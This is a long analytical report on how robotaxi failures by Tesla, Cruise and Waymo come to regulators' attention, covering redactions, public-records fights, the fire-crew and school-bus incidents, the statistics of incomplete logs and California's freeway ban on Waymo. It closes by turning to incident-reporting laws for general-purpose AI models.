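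Tesla still redacts nearly all its reports on driver assistance, claiming confidentiality for all three fields on virtually every one. Those reports make up about 85% of the industry's total and cover nearly 4,000 crashes, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with such systems than anyone else's, so its large share of the reports is not in itself evidence of worse technology.

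Journalists can work out some of what is withheld. Lambert matches the fields that remain visible, such as the city, month, time and speed, to local news stories that report fatal crashes without mentioning driver assistance. In October he identified a crash in which a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 in New Jersey and killed a school board member from Pennsylvania. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data show a driver-assistance system was engaged, but the public cannot read Tesla's account of what happened.

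The redactions can even hide what type of automation was in use. NHTSA now sorts crashes by the type engaged just before impact, but companies can enter "Unknown, see Narrative" and also redact the narrative. NHTSA leaves reports with that entry out of its charts.

Even Consumer Reports, which objects to the redactions, accepts that some technical specifications may be trade secrets. NHTSA could protect those specifications and publish the rest without a new law, by rejecting any confidentiality claim that covers an entire narrative. The April ruling makes this less likely because it gives companies a precedent to cite.

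### When the regulator keeps the file closed

Governments also withhold robotaxi records on their own initiative. In late October 2023, days after the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, a journalist at 404 Media asked the department for its video, incident reports and emails about the October 2 crash. *Cruise incident* (Koebler, 2023), a page on the public-records site MuckRock, contains the exchange. On November 17 the DMV replied that it had found such records but would not release them. It cited a section of California law that does not require agencies to disclose investigatory files compiled for licensing purposes.

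The DMV had good reason to be careful at that point. Cruise was contesting the department's account of the briefing and wanted its permits back, and publishing evidence too early can make an investigation harder. Some footage also showed a badly injured woman. But the exemption permits the department to withhold records without requiring it to. The DMV withheld everything it had found, when it could have released some records or promised to do so once the case was over.

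Emails that officials wrote on the afternoon of October 3 might have helped settle what those officials saw at the briefing, but the emails were kept secret to protect the investigation. As a result, most of the public record came from Cruise, and the most detailed account came from its own lawyers.

California's 2026 rules require companies to send the DMV their full federal crash reports, so the DMV should know much more about the next serious crash than it knew about Cruise's. But if the DMV again treats the whole file as exempt from public disclosure, the public may learn little more than before.

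### Austin, where the state asks for promises

Texas, Tesla's home state, requires far less information from robotaxi companies than California does. Under a 2025 law, S.B. 2807, a company gets a permit largely on the basis of its own written assurances about what its cars can do. The application does not require a crash history, mileage or a count of how often remote staff step in, and the law does not require regular reports like California's monthly and quarterly ones.

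The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles therefore depends heavily on federal reports to learn how the cars drive. NHTSA says it cannot share confidential parts of a crash narrative with state governments, so while Tesla hid its narratives, state officials who looked up a crash in Austin would have seen the same redacted text as the public. Tesla lifted the redactions in the same month that the permit requirement took effect, which spared the department a serious gap in its information. But Tesla could start claiming confidentiality again, and Texas has no rule like California's that would get the department the full text anyway.

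Even with the narratives, the two remote-control crashes in Austin would probably not have justified action against a permit, because the law allows it only when there is a danger of serious bodily injury. Hitting a fence at 8 miles per hour under remote control falls well short of that standard, although the same mistake beside a crowded pavement might meet it.

Little of what Tesla has told federal officials about its Austin service is public. NHTSA wrote to the company on July 1, 2025, shortly after the launch, asking about matters such as the size of the fleet. Tesla answered in meetings and requested confidentiality, and no public version of the answer exists, according to Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025).

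Much the same happened with the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, which Tesla put into commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. Tesla itself had certified that the car met all applicable federal safety standards. On the day the service began, NHTSA opened an audit to examine the basis for that certification, including whether Tesla had relied on treating some standards as inapplicable, as NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) explains. Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of its answers contains no information.

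Tesla has a better claim to secrecy here than it had for the crash narratives, because technical data on a new vehicle could help a competitor. But a plain list of the standards that Tesla considers inapplicable would reveal little about its engineering, and passengers might want to see it because the car has no brake pedal.

Making every document public would still leave out failures that no one has to report. A robotaxi that speeds past a school without hitting anything triggers no crash report. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition about Tesla robotaxis that came with links to three videos rather than crash reports.

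## Failures that outsiders found first

Anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate a suspected defect, which is how the three videos of Tesla robotaxis in school zones reached the agency. NHTSA received the petition on September 23, 2026, and on October 9 opened a file, DP26010, to decide whether to investigate. The file covers an estimated 1,000 cars and lists four incidents, with no crashes or injuries. That total seems to count the petition itself along with the three videos.

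NHTSA has 120 days from receipt to grant or deny a petition, so its deadline for this one is about January 21, 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). Granting the petition would start a formal investigation, which could end in a recall. Tesla did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment (Claims Journal, 2026, *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones*).

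Three videos may show that a few cars drove too fast, but not how often it happens. Even the number of cars in service is unclear. Community trackers had counted only a few dozen in June, and Lambert suspects that NHTSA's estimate includes cars that Tesla has registered in Texas but isn't using. Tesla could probably work out how often its cars speed past schools by comparing their recorded speeds with the posted limits during restricted hours. NHTSA can demand that comparison, and if the petition prompts it to do so, the petition will have been useful even if the three videos are unrepresentative.

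### Fire crews in San Francisco

In 2023, San Francisco firefighters began writing "Unusual Occurrence" reports about Cruise and Waymo cars that got in their way. Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, obtained about 15 of them that May. By August there were about 55, most of them written since May, and the department had renamed them "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" reports, according to a later Mission Local article (2023).

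City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) sorts about 50 incident reports by type. Some driverless cars blocked fire crews on their way to an emergency or at the entrance to a fire station. Others drove into a fire scene, or touched or nearly hit firefighters or their equipment. The city presented this evidence to the California Public Utilities Commission on August 7, three days before the commission voted on letting Cruise and Waymo run paid services throughout the city at all hours. Neither company disclosed its own count, so the city could not tell how many incidents its crews had missed.

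The CPUC approved the expansion by 3 votes to 1 (Fortune, 2023). A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, which sent the car's passenger to hospital and led Cruise to halve its fleet (Hetzner, 2023, *GM’s Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco’s*). The crash had a faster effect than the 55 written warnings.

The fire reports reached NHTSA through Congress. In September 2023, Nancy Pelosi and Kevin Mullin, who represented the area, cited them in a letter asking the agency to collect more detailed data on Cruise's and Waymo's cars (Rep. Kevin Mullin's office, *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo To Turn Over Safety Data*, 2023).

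Almost three years later, in July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. He called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency" (Shepardson, 2026, *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, U.S. says*). The agency planned to hear the companies' solutions by the end of that month (Reuters, 2026, *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says*). San Francisco's firefighters had got the information to regulators within months, so a lack of notice does not explain the delay.

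### The power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Social media videos soon showed Waymo cars stopped in the street with hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Within three days, a California regulator was looking into the stalls, as Republic World's *California Examines Incidents of Stalled Waymo Robotaxis After San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported.

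Waymo (2026) later explained the cause to the CPUC. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. At about 5 p.m. far more requests than usual began to arrive, and staff took longer to answer. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its rides at about 5:55 p.m.

The CPUC asked how many times the cars had stopped. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a conference on January 9, Waymo's representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. The company claimed that the total was confidential. Three weeks later it disclosed the 1,593 stops of two minutes or more already described, and said that 829 cars had been in the affected area between noon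 and 11 p.m. It reserved the right to keep such figures confidential in future.

City staff had compiled a much shorter list. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency combined 311 and 911 calls with reports from fire department leaders and transit operators, and counted several calls about one event as a single incident. It believes it missed many others because staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork.

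Fire dispatch records describe the consequences of three stops. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car so that other crews could get in. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car fully blocked Grant Avenue while a fire crew was trying to reach a burning building. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city first told robotaxi companies to avoid the area.

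Waymo and the city each knew things that the other did not. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city had records of at least four such incidents. But the city did not know where most of the 1,593 stops happened or how long they lasted. The CPUC receives detailed data on stops, which Waymo asks it to keep confidential. SFMTA wants the commission to reject those requests so that the city can check, for example, which cars stopped near a fire station. The city's need for the information is stronger than Waymo's case for confidentiality. Competitors might learn from a full map of stops where Waymo's software performs poorly, but anyone on the pavement can already see a stopped car.

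An earlier warning came on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line five times without an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. California did not yet require companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

After the power cut, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in questions from its cars about dark traffic signals. It also created a way to mark a blackout area so that the cars need to send fewer of these questions.

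### School buses in Austin

A television report from Atlanta led the Austin school district to discover that Waymo cars were illegally passing its buses. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and down its left side while students were getting off. A local station, WXIA-TV, broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a bus (Michigan Public, 2025).

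NHTSA opened an inquiry on October 17, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives "Media Reports" as the reason. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Austin's school buses have cameras that film vehicles passing while the stop arm, a folding stop sign on the side of the bus, is out. After the Atlanta incident, the school district's police reviewed their footage and found that Waymo cars had done the same thing in Austin. An assistant police chief told Fox 7 Austin that the bus drivers had not reported any of these incidents (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*).

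On October 29, with 12 illegal school bus passes on video, Austin ISD's lawyer asked Waymo to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in fines, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo wrote on November 5 that software updates were in place. But in its November 20 letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district counted 19 violations, five of them after that assurance. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

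The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road on school mornings and afternoons until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its latest update had already made the cars better than human drivers around school buses.

Waymo's recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), helps explain the five later violations. Waymo installed the update in stages between November 5 and November 17. If its letter to the district referred to this update, Waymo had only just begun installing it when it gave its assurance, and some of the five cars may still have been running the old software.

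The fault came from a feature designed to keep Waymo's cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. As a result, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car would drive on. Waymo recalled 3,067 systems on December 10 and said the behaviour had caused no collisions.

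Waymo had also detected the problem itself. The notice says that the company found the first known case through "field monitoring" on September 22, the day of the Atlanta incident, but does not say where, so this may or may not be the same event. In October, Waymo's engineers identified the fault while investigating a rise in illegal passes. No rule required the company to report those passes to NHTSA as they happened, because they had not led to a crash.

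NHTSA acted faster when it had a report from the company. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation five days later, prompted by a report under the Standing General Order, according to its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). It had taken 25 days after the Atlanta incident, for which it had only a media report. A collision with a child would probably have got quicker attention anyway, but because the company had to report it, NHTSA did not have to wait for someone to film it.

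Austin's school buses kept recording violations by Waymo cars after the recall. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists incidents on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12. By late January the district had documented 23 violations and the NTSB had opened its own investigation, according to Education Week (2026).

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

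Most of the Waymo school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, but this is less damning than it sounds. The fleet ran the faulty software widely for about two months before the fix, and almost a year has passed since. If the cars illegally passed 20 buses in those two months and 30 in the nine school months that followed, most incidents would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen by two-thirds. The real numbers could be better or worse, but NHTSA withheld the total, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

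Waymo's clean record since March is encouraging where buses have cameras. Elsewhere, a car could pass a stopped bus without anyone issuing a citation.

### Austin's incident log

The City of Austin's dashboard is a separate record of robotaxi problems. When it launched, the plan was for city staff to pass residents' reports to both the companies and the state's transport department, according to KVUE. One member of the city's Downtown Commission objected that city workers were doing the companies' work.

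The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by March 2026 the log contained 230 entries going back to 2023. They include collisions, near misses, and cars that blocked traffic or ignored police officers' directions. On October 19, 2024, for example, one Waymo car drove past security near a university football game, and another partly blocked an intersection and held up a bus with an escort. Police reported both, according to Axios' *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis* (2024). Residents had complained about cars that nearly hit pedestrians or idled on their streets all night.

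A count that mixes near misses with idling cars is a poor measure of danger. It also depends on how many people know about the log and bother to call. The entries are more useful individually, as leads to check against a car's data. According to city slides, Austin has set up a working group to standardize how its staff document incidents, which should make the entries easier to check.

San Francisco has a similar online form that asks for the time, place, company and any photos or video. The city uses the answers in discussions with regulators and companies.

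Austin's log probably misses many of the school bus violations, because the school district is separate from the city and has its own police. Comparing the city's log with the district's records can still give an idea of how much both have missed.

### Estimating what two lists missed

Suppose a city's log contains 60 robotaxi incidents from one year. Bus drivers in the same city have independently recorded 40, and 12 incidents appear on both lists. The log therefore contains 12 of the bus drivers' 40 incidents, or 30%. If it contains the same share of all incidents, its 60 entries are 30% of a total of 200.

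The general formula is

N ≈ n1 × n2 / m

where N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the numbers of incidents on each list, and m is the number on both. Here, 60 × 40 / 12 = 200. The two lists together contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different incidents, so an estimated 112 escaped both. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks.

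The method assumes that incidents on one list are no more likely than others to be on the second. Robotaxi incidents often break this assumption, because almost everyone involved will report a blocked ambulance but hardly anyone will report a car that hesitates at a green light.

Suppose 200 incidents actually occurred, 20 grave and 180 minor, and each list includes 90% of the grave ones and 10% of the minor ones. The table shows the average result.

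| | True number | On list 1 | On list 2 | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grave incidents | 20 | 18 | 18 | 16.2 | 20 |
| Minor incidents | 180 | 18 | 18 | 1.8 | 180 |
| All incidents in one calculation | 200 | 36 | 36 | 18 | 72 |

The single calculation gives 72 incidents instead of 200. Half of the incidents on each list also appear on the other, so each list seems to contain half of all incidents, when it contains 18%. This happens because serious incidents make up nearly all of the overlap. A regulator who trusted the estimate would think the lists had missed 18 incidents, when they had missed 146.

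Separate estimates for grave and minor incidents solve the problem on average, but the estimate for minor incidents is fragile because it depends on one or two matches. It would be 324 with one match and 108 with three.

The estimate can also be too high if people use the two lists for different kinds of incident, or if staff cannot tell that two vague entries describe the same event. San Francisco's records from the power cut have the first problem. The city received reports of 32 of its 42 incidents through 311 and seven through 911, and based on its figures, at most three could be on both lists. Three matches would give an estimate of about 75 incidents, and one match would give 224. But people are supposed to call 911 for emergencies and 311 for everything else, so a small overlap is weak evidence of how many incidents the city missed.

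Austin could run a simpler check by looking for the school district's violations in the city's log. If the log contained two of the first 19, for example, that would suggest it records roughly a tenth of illegal passes of school buses. It would not show what share of blocked ambulances the log records. The search for Waymo's Phoenix crashes in Arizona's state database was a similar test.

### Whether clips and complaints overstate the risk

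Waymo objects that raw counts of its cars' failures lack context. In its filing on the power cut, the company argues that the 1,593 stops do not indicate its cars' effect on traffic, because they include cars waiting in ordinary congestion or behind another stopped vehicle. Waymo also said that its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

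Outsiders sometimes get the numbers wrong. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled, but only 829 were in the area, so the figure must have counted some cars more than once. Videos can mislead too, because people rarely film the cars that cross an intersection normally. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that officials at a city hearing in March 2026 watched footage of fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo cars.

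But Waymo had the missing context and at first refused to share it. Readers also cannot calculate a failure rate from the 7,000 successes, because Waymo did not say how many of the 1,593 stops were at dark signals. An ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late is a serious failure even if the overall failure rate is low.

The objection is stronger when a report makes claims beyond what its writer could observe. In August 2023 San Francisco's fire department reported that two Cruise cars had blocked an ambulance and that the delay contributed to the "poor outcome" of a patient, who died. Cruise denied this, according to Popular Science's *Self-driving taxis blocked an ambulance and the patient died*. Firefighters at the scene are good witnesses to whether a car was in the way, but medical evidence is also needed to judge whether a faster trip would have saved the patient.

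The viral clip showed a single Waymo car passing a school bus. It prompted a search in Austin that found 19 more cases within two months of the first news reports. Waymo then acknowledged a fault that affected its whole driverless fleet.

Context did matter for the January 12 incident. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and it sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles, none of them Waymo's, also passed the bus. A short clip of the Waymo car would not have shown the human drivers' violations or the agent's mistake. Passing the bus was still illegal, but the fuller account suggests a different remedy,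 because the recall had not addressed wrong answers from remote staff.

The human violations raise the question of whether Waymo was any worse than other drivers. The district's buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all vehicles, according to School Transportation News, or about 194 a week over a 36-week school year. Waymo's 1.5 a week in autumn 2025 was less than 1% of that total. Its Austin fleet was also small, at just over 100 cars by the city's count, but robotaxis drive for much more of the day than most private cars.

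District police also pointed out that about 98% of drivers ticketed for passing a bus in the first semester did not get a second ticket, whereas Waymo got many. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, because a company with more than 100 cars has far more chances to get a second ticket than one commuter does.

A fair comparison would divide illegal passes by the number of times a car met a stopped school bus. The district's cameras cannot provide the number of encounters because they record only the vehicles that fail to stop. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo to give that number for every car and to say how it had first learned of each incident.

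## From incident to restriction: Waymo in freeway construction zones, 2026

On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state because they kept driving into lanes closed for roadworks. Nobody had been injured. The DMV acted within six days of the first November incident it cited, but almost six months after seven Waymo cars made a similar mistake in one day.

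### From Phoenix in April to the November ban

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a recall filing that Waymo amended on July 2, contains the company's own chronology of the spring incidents. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives the dates of the two best-known autumn incidents. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) summarizes the later recall from which the autumn totals come.

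| Date in 2026 | What happened | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Waymo cars enter closed freeway sections in Phoenix six times | |
| April 20 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee starts to review the Phoenix incidents | 1 day after the latest ones |
| May 18 | Seven cars enter closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | 29 days after the last Phoenix incidents |
| May 19 | Waymo takes its driverless cars off freeways | 1 day after May 18 |
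| June 8 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall | 21 days after May 18 |
| June 12 | Waymo reports the recall of 3,871 cars to NHTSA | 25 days after May 18 |
| June 25 | Waymo starts to return to freeways | 38 days after May 18 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane incidents | From 98 days after the return |
| November 5 | Three cars enter a closure on US 101 near Burlingame | |
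| November 6 | A car tries to pass a highway patrol traffic break on Interstate 280 | |
| November 9 | Three more closed-lane incidents | |
| November 11 | The DMV bars driverless Waymo cars from freeways | 6 days after November 5 |
| November 17 | The order becomes public, and Waymo confirms a nationwide pause | 12 days after November 5 |
| November 19 | Waymo files a second recall over closed lanes | 14 days after November 5 |

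The Phoenix cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving in Phoenix while it worked on a fix, EVwire reported, but it kept driving on Bay Area freeways. The seven cars there drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. A nationwide pause in April would have prevented the Bay Area incidents if it had lasted a month. That is easier to see in hindsight, because missing a ramp sign and steering between cones may be different faults. Still, California's DMV might have asked about Bay Area freeways if it had known about the Phoenix incidents, and no public record shows that anyone told it.

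Waymo took its cars off freeways within a day of May 18. It did not disclose details of the incidents then, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026) reports that, on the day of the pause, a Bay Area rider posted a phone video of a Waymo car driving through cones with what looked like police vehicles following it. The public could see one such car in May, but learned only from the June recall that there had been seven.

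Federal rules give a company five working days to report a safety defect once it has determined that one exists. Waymo met that deadline, counting from its Safety Board's decision on June 8. But the company largely controls when it makes that decision, and the board had asked for more information on June 1 before deciding. The wait did little harm because the cars were already off the freeways, but it would have mattered much more if they had still been driving there while the board deliberated.

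The incident that drew the most attention in November happened outside a construction zone, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, where highway patrol officers were holding back traffic to clear debris. A Waymo car approached the stopped line and tried to go around it. Rivers reported that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder and that an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter reported in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a passenger's video of the encounter had more than 3.3 million views by November 17.

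The three incidents on November 9 happened two days before the order and may have prompted it, but the DMV's public statements do not mention them. They could even be the US 101 entry under another date, since KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on November 17, put that entry in the previous week. If so, the DMV acted within two days. But KQED dated the Interstate 280 incident just as loosely, so November 5 remains the more likely date for the US 101 entry.

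### Who told the DMV

No public document shows how the DMV learned of any of these events. The closest evidence is Waymo's June statement to TechCrunch, quoted by EVwire, that it had "proactively notified state and federal regulators" about the events in May. In the statement, Waymo did not specify which state agency it told, when it did so or whether it described all seven cars.

DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED what had happened on US 101, but KQED did not report how the department found out. State highway patrol officers saw the whole encounter on Interstate 280. The DMV could have learned of it from them, from Waymo, or from the video.

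California's reporting rules did not clearly require Waymo to report these events. Waymo says none of them involved a collision, so they did not count as crashes, and a car that drives all the way through a work zone is not immobilized. If a highway patrol officer had issued a notice of noncompliance, Waymo would have had to forward it to the DMV, but none of the news reports mentions one.

The DMV can also ask a company for every incident of a given type, and the autumn totals show why it should. If each car counts as one incident, those on US 101 and Interstate 280 make up at most four of the eight incidents between October 1 and November 6. The DMV's public account omits at least four others. The department may have known about them, since it referred to "recurring incursions", or it may have learned of them from the recall.

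It is also unclear when Waymo learned of the incidents. If it noticed the first autumn incident on October 1, its cars stayed on California's freeways for another 41 days, though it had needed only one day to stop them in May. But Waymo may have found the earlier incidents only in November, by searching its logs after the US 101 entry. A regulator could ask Waymo for the date on which staff first identified each incident, which would settle this.

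### What the order does

On August 14, three months before the order, California Public Utilities Commission staff approved a larger service area for Waymo (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026) but left it to the DMV to judge whether the cars drive safely.

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) lists road type among its DMV-approved operating conditions. The DMV could therefore remove freeways from the permit and leave the rest in place, an option it did not have in the Cruise case.

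The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard". *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) presented the order as a result of the viral video. Groveman said the traffic break contributed, but the DMV's finding is about construction zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present".

Waymo could object that its cars had entered closed lanes 24 times, 13 in spring and 11 in autumn, without hitting anyone. That record is less reassuring than it sounds. When something has not happened in n tries, a common rule of thumb gives the highest rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence:

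highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / n

For 24 entries, this gives about 12%, so the true chance of a collision on each entry could be anywhere from near zero to about one in eight. Because workers were on foot and cars were moving at freeway speed, the DMV was right not to wait for more data.

The order covers Waymo's deployment permit and its permit for driverless testing. Waymo can still carry passengers on city streets, and it continues to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that, to regain driverless access to freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their approved conditions. The DMV has set no date for a decision.

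Groveman said the November incidents happened despite "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after May 18. It isn't clear whose restrictions Groveman meant. Waymo describes its May pause as voluntary and says in its recall filing that its own safety committee made the decision. If the DMV also issued an order in May, it does not appear to have published that order.

The DMV took six days to make the November order public and gave no reason for the delay. A company needs to receive such an order at once, and so do regulators in other states where the same software drives on freeways.

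### Why the June fix did not hold

Waymo's June update was supposed to help the cars recognize freeway construction zones, treat them as more important than other hazards, and slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures beforehand and to let remote staff do more if a car entered one. All the affected cars had the new software by June 29.

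Waymo has not publicly explained why this was not enough, and it has only partly explained the spring incidents. In its recall filing, it left the field for the cause blank but wrote that the cars wrongly put avoiding other hazards first, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The difference matters because the first problem requires changing the car's priorities and the second requires better detection.

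One plausible explanation is that the fix covered only some situations. According to Waymo's filing, the update improved how a car responds to emergency vehicles when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. The traffic break on Interstate 280 was for debris, so a car that correctly recognized that it was not in a construction zone might not have used the new behaviour.

A later software release could also have weakened the fix. A Waymo update did introduce the fault that made its cars pass stopped school buses. The 98-day gap between the return to freeways and the first listed autumn incident fits this explanation, but Waymo may have just started its count on October 1, so earlier incidents may be missing.

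Fleet growth is a weaker explanation. The November recall covers 4,488 cars, about 16% more than the June recall. If the fix had worked, an increase of that size would not have led to 11 incidents in 40 days, though Waymo could also have been sending each car onto freeways more often.

### What a regulator can verify about a software fix

A regulator can easily check whether a company has installed an update. In its letter acknowledging the June recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA reminded Waymo to file eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. Such reports track how many vehicles have received the remedy, which is useful in a recall of brake hoses, where owners may take years to visit a garage. But Waymo owns its cars and updated all of them within two weeks, so by this measure the recall was complete more than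 three months before the autumn incidents.

Whether the update works is much harder to check. Waymo's amended filing describes the remedy but includes no test results. A regulator would need to know how many closures the cars had encountered since the update and how many they had entered.

A short record without errors doesn't show that errors are rare. If the fleet passes 1,000 closures after an update without entering any, it could still, by the same rule of thumb, be entering up to 3 in every 1,000. That would be up to three entries a week if the cars meet 1,000 closures a week. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, they would have to pass about 30,000 closures without entering any.

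Waymo can get evidence faster than that by running new software on recordings of the 24 known incidents, or by setting up closures on a test track. A regulator should ask for these results, but they mainly show that the cars can handle situations Waymo already knows about. The DMV could combine them with a gradual return to freeways, for example by letting a small number of cars drive there at night with a specialist in the driver's seat and counting how often the specialist has to intervene.

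The DMV would also need to keep checking, because Waymo can update its software without the department's approval, and the version that passes review could be out of date a few weeks later. With a monthly count of how many closures Waymo's cars encountered and how many they entered, broken down by software version, the department would learn that the problem had returned much sooner than it would from a viral video.

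### Waymo's position and the latest recalls

Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and stressed that the US 101 entries caused no injuries or collisions. It says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury.

"Isolated" is fair if the incidents are measured against all of Waymo's rides. The company gives more than half a million rides a week, so 11 incidents in 40 days is about one for every 260,000 rides. But most of those rides probably went nowhere near a closed freeway lane, so the rate among rides that did is probably much higher. Waymo has not published that rate or a comparison with human drivers, who also sometimes drive into work zones.

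The crash figures do not resolve the DMV's concern either, because a company can have an excellent crash record and still have a fault that would eventually kill a road worker. The figures cover all of Waymo's driverless miles, but the company began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. They also count only crashes, so they leave out cases where a car enters a work zone without crashing.

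Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Rivers reported that it still had no remedy on November 30, and Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The other concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall follows a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished installing a fix for this second problem on November 6, 13 days before it filed the recall.

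California's order does not apply outside the state. Waymo also offered freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, Aguilar Prieto reported, and stopped them voluntarily. News reports do not give the exact day it stopped, so it is unclear whether riders in Phoenix were still using freeways after California had found the practice too dangerous. The order also does not prevent Waymo from resuming freeway rides in Arizona before it satisfies California's DMV.

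## Which lessons hold for reporting failures of other AI systems

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require companies training the most powerful general-purpose AI models to report failures to a government, as robotaxi companies already must. People use these models to answer questions and write software, and some work as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers with little supervision. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted a reporting duty for these models, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

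### The three laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same threshold and nearly the same definition of a reportable incident. New York's governor signed the current version on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

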